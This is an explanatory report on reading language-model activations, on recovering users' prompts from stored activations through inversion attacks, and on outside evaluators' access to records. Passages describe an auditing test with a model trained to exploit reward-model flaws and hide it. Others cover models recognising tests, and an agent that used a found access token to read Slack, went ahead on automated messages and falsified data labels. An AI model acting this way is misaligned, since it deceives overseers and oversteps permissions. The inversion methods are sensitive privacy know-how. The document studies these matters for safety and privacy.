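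The team got better evidence by changing the conditions. When they added a vector representing being in a test to the model's activations, measured awareness of being tested rose on all six evaluations. Subtracting the vector lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

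Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the network tracks the difference between tests and real use, but question whether that state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. Some descriptions counted as showing test awareness fit this reading, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues treat the measure as relative, so a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

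Whether the internal state changes what the model does matters more for safety testing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared in a test. A developer could repeat a test with these representations removed and compare the results.

### Asking questions about an activation

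Other researchers train a model to answer specific questions about activations. In LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, the training examples come from conversations in which an instruction, such as a request to talk about quantum mechanics, has set some property of the conversation. During training, the model receives activations from the conversation and a question about that property, and the instruction provides the correct answer. An *activation oracle* is a more general version, usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads.

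An analyst can ask an oracle whether a model recognised a test, instead of waiting for a description to mention it. But the oracle can construct a plausible answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by 10 per cent either way. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder's description is produced without a question, so an unexpected theme in it, such as the user's nationality, is stronger evidence than the same theme in an oracle's answer.

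Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the main problems with current oracles are that they make things up and give vague answers. Their improved training made the oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. A negative answer is also hard to interpret, because an activation may represent a concept that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

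### Invented or copied descriptions

A fluent description may be false, but an analyst can check any claims it makes about the input text. According to The Decoder, descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoders were right about general topics around 64 per cent of the time and about specific details 24 per cent of the time. For a text on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. They can't measure the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no text to compare them with.

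Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final training phase that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A true description may also be useless if it only repeats the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a model that saw only the original text with two methods of reading activations: LatentQA, which involves training, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt without further training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

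| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, no training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations gave no advantage on average. When the describing model knew facts that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. The study did not cover natural language autoencoders, but it shows that an evaluation has to control for what the describing model already knows.

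Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested autoencoders, oracles and sparse autoencoders on mistakes that models make in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the team renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost vanished. For many such cases, they gave a language model the transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the three tools improved the model's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected the behaviour.

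Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors that predicted a hint's effect very well. However, those monitors could use the whole conversation at every layer, while a standard autoencoder describes one token at one layer. The limit may therefore be how much a description covers, though the two studies used different tasks.

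### Checking a description

The reconstruction score is the most direct evidence that the descriptions are not invented, since a description unrelated to the activation would not help to rebuild it. To check that the two copies had not developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their passages or translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly. The descriptions are also unlikely to copy the text wholesale, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and training included activations from longer texts, though some do quote sentences.

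Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. The score measures how closely vectors match, not whether a statement is true. It also weights all parts of the vector equally. In Anthropic's analysis of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents concepts, the part that the Jacobian lens can read accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for replacing the much larger remainder. A description with an FVE of 0.8 could therefore miss the part that determines what the model says.

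**Planted facts** test whether a description contains something the analyst knows is there. In the cleanest version, the planted fact does not appear in the text. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations with either a positive or a negative sign, and trained monitors could identify the sign. The monitors could not have copied the answer from the text, but a yes-or-no answer is much simpler than a description.

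Anthropic's planted fact was more realistic. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in *reward models*, which score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. According to The Decoder, auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12 per cent of runs without seeing the training data, while agents limited to conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

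The autoencoder in this test started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. Its description of the study may have come from those weights instead of the activations. The finding would be useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions accurately reflect the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of activations add anything to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an analyst with a stronger model might not have needed the activations.

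**Interventions** test whether editing a description changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

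That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, and a random vector had less effect. Šekrst and Geld say this shows that the state influences the choice, but not that the state is a belief, because the edit may work like an extra instruction. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

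A description can also lead researchers to evidence outside the network, such as in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

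## Protecting the people whose data is in the records

Activations can reveal what a user wrote as well as how the model handled it. A developer who deletes a conversation's text but keeps its activations has therefore not anonymised the conversation. Someone who obtains the activations may be able to reconstruct the text through an *inversion attack*.

An attacker can easily recover the text from vectors recorded at the bottom of the network, because each token's first vector comes straight from a table and can be looked up in reverse. Work from 2025 and 2026 contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that deeper layers are safer because the network has mixed and transformed the vectors many times by then.

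### Why activations identify the text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's vector at the last token when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $s$. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

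for all prompts up to the model's length limit.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of weights has probability zero of landing on it. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the prompts different vectors, for instance by making a head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and since the number of possible prompts is finite, they separate all of them with probability one. Training by gradient descent can change the distribution of possible weights but cannot concentrate it on the thin set.

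The theorem assumes random starting weights, a finite number of training steps of limited size, and smooth functions throughout the network. Its conclusion would fail if someone deliberately gave two tokens the same vector. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once they are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a stored vector. But almost all possible prompts of that length are meaningless strings of tokens, so this limit does little to protect ordinary text.

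Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such coincidences by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They defined a match as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. They found no matches in any model, even when they stored the weights with only 4 or 8 bits per number. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

If the map from prompts to activations is one-to-one, only one prompt fits a given set of activations, but an attacker may still be unable to find it. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token prompts, too many to try. However, an attacker who has the vectors at every position can work out the prompt one token at a time, because each vector depends only on the tokens up to that position. Recovering a ten-token prompt this way takes at most 1.28 million trials.

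With this shortcut and full access to the weights, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. They also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. Their theorem implies that prompts can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave this to future work.

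### What attackers have recovered

How much text an attacker can recover depends heavily on the method, even with the same model and full access to it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), an attack on GPT-2's last layer recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. A longer search with more candidate tokens raised this to 97.5 per cent, but took 28 seconds per token instead of 15. The mistakes were mostly in common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy because names and diagnoses are content words. The attacker can also check whether the attack worked by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the activations.

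Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested much longer prompts and larger models. But they first compared several kinds of record on 479 prompts to Llama-2-7B, none longer than 63 tokens. For each layer, the table gives the results of the attack with the highest exact-match rate. It also gives the results of earlier methods that use the model's output. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered, on a scale from 0 to 100.

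| What the attacker had | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Activations, layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Activations, layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Activations, layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Activations, layer 32 (last) | 4.0% | 56.0 |
| Next-token probabilities | 25.4% | 75.2 |
| The model's answer | 16.2% | 75.9 |

The last layer looks safest because the attack is weak. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer's activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information as the probabilities. Słowikowski and Majewski's success with GPT-2's last layer also suggests that the attack is the limitation. A low recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that a record is safe, because someone may later develop a better attack.

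Dong and colleagues also tried to recover long prompts from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They recovered the longest, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, with a token F1 of 86.88. On the 25 longest prompts from a mental health dataset, the best settings gave an average token F1 of 97.88. None of these prompts was recovered exactly, but the errors were often small, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the attack recovered half or more of the long coding prompts exactly. Larger models offered no obvious protection. At the same attack settings, the team recovered mental health prompts more accurately from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion one, though the attack took seven times as long.

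These attacks need the model's weights. Dong and colleagues also considered an outside safety auditor who may read the activations but not the weights. This auditor can submit prompts, collect the resulting activations and train a second model to translate activations back into text. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this gave a token F1 of about 91 for mental health prompts but only 60 for coding prompts, which were less like the second model's training examples.

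In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied services in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers and pass the activations on. Their attack let a dishonest volunteer who ran the last quarter of Llama-65B recover 88.4 per cent of a prompt's tokens, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method. It still recovered 85.4 per cent from a fine-tuned version when the volunteer knew only the public base model and the fine-tuning changes to their own layers.

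All these models are open, so anyone can run them. Someone who stole only an archive of a closed model's activations, and could neither run the model nor collect new activations from it, would have a much harder task. But the developer's own staff would have everything the strongest attacks require.

### Do smaller records leak less?

A developer might keep only a summary of the activations, such as their average over a conversation, a probe's score or a count of how often a feature was active. A smaller record can hold less of the text, but it may still hold enough to reveal personal information. One vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes 8 KB, about twice as much as the text of a 1,000-token conversation.

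**One vector per conversation.** Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work that recovered readable text from *sentence embeddings*, single vectors that each represent a passage's meaning. Developers train embedding models to capture meaning, so the result may not carry over to a plain average of activations. But a language model's last-token vector also draws on the whole prompt, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs a prompt's approximate meaning from one such vector of 2,048 numbers. A single vector probably hides the exact wording of a long conversation better than it hides the subject.

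Even a small part of a record can reveal a private fact. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines hybrid models, which replace part of the key-value cache with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates after each token. In a test on one small model, the attacker had access to 8,192 of the state's 5.5 million numbers, or 0.15 per cent. For each number, the attacker saw only how many 1s its eight-bit code contained. A classifier trained on other people's conversations then tried to identify a private fact with four possible values. It was right 69 and 83 per cent of the time in two runs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With just 32 numbers, chosen because they were informative, it was right 75 per cent of the time in both runs. The people were invented, and each test covered only 32 people.

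The team also checked whether numbers collected for one purpose reveal other information. On a second model, they fixed the set of numbers first and then tried to predict two further instructions in each user's prompt. They were right for 47 and 45 of 128 people, compared with about 32 expected from guessing. The leak was small, but a developer who keeps part of an activation for one probe can't assume that it reveals only what that probe measures.

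A probe score reveals the property that the probe measures. If a developer stores a high score from a probe for suicidal thoughts next to an account name, the score itself is a sensitive health record. Scores from many probes together form a more detailed profile. A four-byte score cannot contain the wording of a conversation, because it has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

Storing a list of the sparse autoencoder features active at each token protects privacy little more than storing the activations, because the autoencoder's decoder can approximately reconstruct the activations from the list. A feature's total count over 100,000 conversations reveals very little about any one of them, unless the feature is so rare that only one or two people contributed to the count.

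The argument for probe scores and totals is based on this arithmetic, not on evidence that attacks have failed. A developer should therefore run an inversion attack on such records before relying on them.

Keeping only the model's answers also leaks information, as the last row of the table suggests. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improved on the earlier methods, raising the overlap between recovered and real prompts by an average of 4.77 percentage points across nine datasets. Common defences provided limited protection.

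### Testing the defences

Random noise hides a token only if the noise is large enough to make the token's activation resemble another token's. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their attack still succeeds if the noise moves each vector by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

Dong and colleagues tested several ways of altering the activations that a user's device sends to a server, which then completes the answer. They measured how much each method reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They tested the methods against the attacker who had trained a translation model without seeing the weights.

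| Defence | Effect on MMLU | Effect on inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 or 8 bits | Little or none | Almost none |
| Deleting 70% or more of the numbers at random | Close to guessing | Recovered text still similar in meaning |
| Noise of 0.01 added to the input vectors | Below 40% | Almost none |
| Noise of 0.05 or 0.1 added to the input vectors | Close to guessing | Attack largely fails |
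| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ = 5,000 | Mild drop | Almost none |

*Differential privacy* limits how much any output can depend on the private input. If $M$ is the process that adds the noise, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing the input can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but with $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ the limit is so high that the guarantee is meaningless. Stronger privacy settings made the model almost useless and still didn't stop the attack.

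The attack that uses the model's weights was more fragile and recovered nothing meaningful even at the mildest of these differential privacy settings. But Qu and colleagues' method still recovered 79.5 per cent of tokens after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, so adding noise doesn't reliably make full access safe either.

Unlike the systems in these tests, an archive lets the developer add noise after the model has answered, so the noise doesn't affect the answers users see. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cut the accuracy of recovering the private fact to between 49 and 55 per cent, and doubling the noise cut it to between 37 and 42 per cent. The same noise would also weaken later analysis, such as a safety probe that reads the records. A developer should therefore use the same noisy records to measure both how well the probe still works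 and how much an attacker can recover.

**Redaction before storage.** Software can replace names and addresses in a transcript before saving it, but the model has already processed them by then. Attention copies information from a name into the vectors of later tokens, so deleting the activations at the name is not enough. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that recurrent state can keep a fact after it is gone from the visible prompt. Their attack also predicted personal attributes, such as a writer's age, that the text may not state.

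A safer method is to redact the text first, run the model again on the redacted version and store only those activations. They can't contain a name that the model never received, but they differ from the activations behind the original answer, which matters if the removed words influenced that answer. Paraphrasing made the monitors of Oldfield, Im and colleagues less accurate, and heavy redaction could have a similar effect.

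**Encryption.** Encrypting stored records protects them from someone who steals the disks, but not from an authorised reader with the key. Giving each user's records a separate key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every copy of those records unreadable, including backups. *Homomorphic encryption* would allow computation on activations without decrypting them, but Dong and colleagues consider it currently far too slow. They recommend *confidential computing*, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated from other software on the machine. Some current processors and GPUs support this.

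Isolation can fail even when no one reads another user's text or activations. On a GPU divided between users, Fu and colleagues inferred a writer's age from the power consumption of the whole device. They had not turned on confidential computing, so the test does not show whether it would have helped.

Deleting records sooner limits the damage from a theft or leak, though it doesn't protect the records still on file. A service that handles a million conversations a day holds 30 million if it keeps each for 30 days, and about 180 million if it keeps each for six months. A thief could take all of them at once. Fu and colleagues mention a case in 2026 in which one misconfigured server made hundreds of millions of chatbot messages publicly readable.

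The order of deletion also matters. If the developer deletes the text first, a user may believe the conversation is gone when it can still be reconstructed from the activations. Deleting the activations first avoids this, and the developer can recompute them while it still has the text. Storing a year of activations would be expensive anyway.

**Aggregate reporting.** Developers can publish totals instead of individual cases. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard incident reports replace free text with categories broad enough that each contains several incidents. They warn that an attacker could file fake reports to isolate a real one. If an attacker has filed nine reports in a category and the published total is ten, the remaining report must be someone else's.

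Differential privacy works much better for published counts than for activations. If each person contributes at most one conversation, removing one person changes a count by at most one, so a little noise is enough. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method changes a published count by one on average. That would hardly affect a count of 10,000, but it would hide whether a particular person belonged to a group of one or two.

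### The duty to delete and the duty to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Replacing a name with a code is called *pseudonymisation*, and the data remains personal for anyone who can link the code back to the person. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

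Inversion makes that exception harder to apply to activations. A recipient who can reconstruct a message containing a name and address can identify its writer, even if the developer removed the account name from the file. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should have the same duties for stored activations as for prompts. Their argument is not a court's finding, but the recovery rates support it for activations saved at every token. It is less convincing for a single probe score.

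The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to log tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the delegation of tasks. They also consider six months too short for some attacks that gradually corrupt an agent's memory.

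A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their chats.

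According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's terms in 2025 allowed it to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, or for as long as the law required. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered zero retention to approved customers. As the paper describes them, these terms cover inputs and outputs and don't mention activations or hidden reasoning separately. Hidden reasoning is arguably an output, but activations are neither inputs nor outputs. A customer should therefore ask whether a zero-retention promise also covers reasoning, activations, probe scores and any cache that outlasts the request.

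Zero retention protects users from later leaks, but it may make a thorough investigation impossible after something goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting zero retention to customers who meet strict criteria, which could reduce the risk of misuse. For riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions, they suggest storing logs beyond the default period even if nobody has reported an incident.

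### A sample retention schedule

The schedule below is an example, not legal advice. It is for a hypothetical company whose AI agent screens job applications in the EU after the high-risk rules have taken effect. It is based on the assumption that the event log, which contains no message text, meets the AI Act's requirements. The company's lawyers would have to confirm this.

| Record | Normal period | During an investigation or court order | Reason |
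|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token | 7 days | Keep those for the affected cases | The company can recompute them while it has the text and the checkpoint |
| Full transcript, with reasoning and tool results | 30 days | Keep | Contains applicants' personal details but is the main evidence |
| Probe scores for each application | 30 days | Keep | May reveal sensitive facts about an applicant |
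| Event log: times, model version, tools used, alarms | 7 months | Keep | One month more than the legal minimum |
| Monthly totals, with noise added | 5 years | No change | Reveal almost nothing about any one applicant |

Suppose the agent screens an application on 1 March 2028. The company deletes the activations on 8 March, the transcript and probe scores on 31 March, and the event log on 1 October. If it opens an investigation on 20 March, it keeps the transcript and recomputes the activations.

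If the applicant first complains of discrimination in June, only the event log is left. It would show which model handled the application and when, but not what the agent wrote about the applicant. Rejected applicants may well take that long to complain, so the company might reasonably keep transcripts for six months too, and restrict who can open them after the first 30 days.

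## Deciding who may see the records

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's records have to take its safety claims on trust. But the records they need to check those claims also reveal information about users, and can help a competitor copy the model or an attacker misuse it. Most developers therefore let selected people see some of the records for a limited time.

### What each record gives away

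A chain of thought is a worked solution, which makes it good training material. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens to reach a one-word answer, an imitator who can see the reasoning has 5,000 more tokens to learn from. In 2025, DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its much larger R1, and they became far better at reasoning. A competitor that collected enough of another company's raw reasoning could do the same. Showing summaries instead of the raw reasoning slows imitation, because summaries omit many of the intermediate steps, but a competitor can still train on the answers.

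Output probabilities can reveal part of the model itself. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a final vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$z = W_U h, \qquad W_U \text{ has } V \text{ rows and } d \text{ columns}$$

Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same $d$ columns. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens and the vector only one number. The logits for every prompt would be a multiple of the same list, such as (2, 1, −1) for one prompt and (4, 2, −2) for another. Someone who saw only the outputs could work out that $d$ is 1. To find $d$ for a real model, an attacker collects many such lists and counts how many are linearly independent.

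*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues, who used output probabilities to recover the unembedding matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. The unembedding matrix is only one of hundreds of matrices in a large model, and the method does not recover the layers below it.

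Access to activations can help someone copy a model more closely, because they can train their own model to match the original's internal vectors as well as its words. They then have thousands of numbers per token to learn from. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who also has *gradients*, which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output, might recover internal parameters or even weights. They cite three studies from 2018 to 2024, two of which are older than today's chatbots. These studies are evidence that such attacks are possible in principle, but they don't show that anyone could copy a leading model this way.

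Agent transcripts can contain working credentials. In one of OpenAI's simulations of everyday coding work, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found an access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Anyone who read an unredacted transcript of a similar real session would get the token too.

Transcripts can also contain dangerous instructions. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI reported the flaws to the browser's developers and withheld the browser's name and the details of the method. This reason for secrecy weakens once users have installed the fix, so an AI developer could release such a transcript later.

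### What each form of access lets a researcher test

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three kinds. With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities, and some ability to retrain the model. *White-box* access lets evaluators view and change everything inside the model. A developer can offer several arrangements within this range.

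**Summarised reasoning** shows the general course of a run, when a summary is available. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had intended to monitor its cyber evaluations by reading summaries, but it found that the interface for ordinary users did not provide them consistently. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent were missing. A researcher who has only summaries also cannot tell what they leave out.

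A model's raw reasoning can show whether it broke a rule by mistake or deliberately. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, Astra asked the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, but in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The tool calls alone would not show whether it had mistaken an automated message for consent, though in some cases the raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the message as automated.

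Evaluators also need a model's raw reasoning to measure how readable and controllable that reasoning is. UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than earlier models' and contained more unclear phrases. The institute expects some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as OpenAI's internal classification of cyber requests. Evaluators may therefore need the developer's documents as well as the reasoning.

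**Output probabilities** can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer with probability $p$ of 1 per cent. An evaluator who estimates this by drawing $n$ answers has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and needs about 2,500 answers to reduce it to 0.2 percentage points. The output probabilities give the figure in a single pass. This is much less useful for agents, whose behaviour depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

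Access to **probe scores** lets a researcher submit prompts and measure how often a developer's probe misses harmful cases or raises false alarms. It does not let the researcher train a probe for a different property. An attacker with the same access can keep rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or by returning only a decision to allow or block.

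**Remote experiments** let researchers obtain a model's activations without receiving its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service built by nnsight's creators, keeps open models loaded on its own machines. Researchers send it nnsight programs and get back only the values they asked to save, so they can train probes or replace activations in a model too large for a university's own computers. If researchers use their own prompts, the results also contain no user conversations.

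The same arrangement could give outsiders access to a closed model, but the operator would need to refuse requests for the weights, which are ordinary variables in the same program, and cap the amount of data it returns. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at one byte per parameter, so copying the weights at 1 GB per day would take nearly three years. The cap is weaker protection against someone training another model to imitate this one, which may need far less data.

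**Work on the developer's premises** can give researchers access to nearly everything without a copy leaving the building. METR and Redwood's visits to OpenAI partly worked this way. Charnock and colleagues describe supervised reading rooms and background checks that other industries use for such visits. The arrangement takes up the developer's staff time, and other researchers cannot easily repeat the work.

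**Full weights** allow every kind of test in this list, including retraining the model for a purpose the developer did not foresee. They also allow every kind of misuse, and the developer can't recall them after a leak. Anyone can already get this access to open models, and most of the evidence for the value of white-box methods comes from those models. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tested a closed model with white-box access.

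### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but it has no fixed list of what this means. Charnock and colleagues explain that a company can meet the requirement through accepted best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods.

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. When the risk and type of test require it, evaluators must also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. For monitoring after release, companies must give outside evaluators the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions.

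Charnock and colleagues infer from the last rule that evaluators should normally get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. This is a reasonable reading, but the code does not state it outright. They propose three levels of access to match the code's three standards:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code's standard | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
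| Records of the model's work | Outputs and raw reasoning | Output probabilities, responses of safety classifiers | Full activations and gradients |
| Changes to the model | Versions with fewer restrictions | Retraining on the evaluator's data | Retraining towards any goal |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

By this reading, a company can meet the code's minimum without showing anyone any activations. The label "grey-box" can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues list viewing activations as a grey-box method, but they don't include it in Level 2, which they describe as grey-box. An evaluator promised grey-box access should ask exactly which records it covers.

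Evaluators often get much less than 20 days. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic had a week or less. During a longer period, though, the developer may change the model, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use.

### What OpenAI showed outside testers

OpenAI's account of the Astra tests shows that access can vary for one model. Ordinary users cannot see the model's raw reasoning. The outside testers in the table had more access, though what they could access differed among them.

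| Tester | Access to Astra | Result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Raw reasoning, and maths tests without written reasoning | Little testing time; no completed tests of how well monitors can follow Astra as an agent |
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with reasoning visible for two | No reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Pre-release versions, including one with refusals removed | Could separate what the model knew from what it refused to say |
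| Four private security-testing organisations | A testing interface that reported which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request | Found no way around the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

Apollo had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so when it measured how often models write that they are being tested, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. As a result, Apollo could not tell how much of the increase came with Astra. It compared Astra directly with GPT-5.6 Sol where it could judge by actions alone. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100.

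UK AISI could compare the reasoning of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 93 per cent of the institute's samples, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent. But the institute could not complete its planned tests on agents, and it made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. The institute's maths result is also hard for most outsiders to check, because OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

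In earlier work on safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and models with certain restrictions removed. The institute could also read the chains of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor models, which helped it find weaknesses faster. OpenAI has therefore been willing to show sensitive reasoning to an outside body for a specific purpose.

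A developer can also answer a question about its records without showing them. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Answering this way takes the developer almost no effort and reveals little, but METR could not check the answer.

### Secrecy or access

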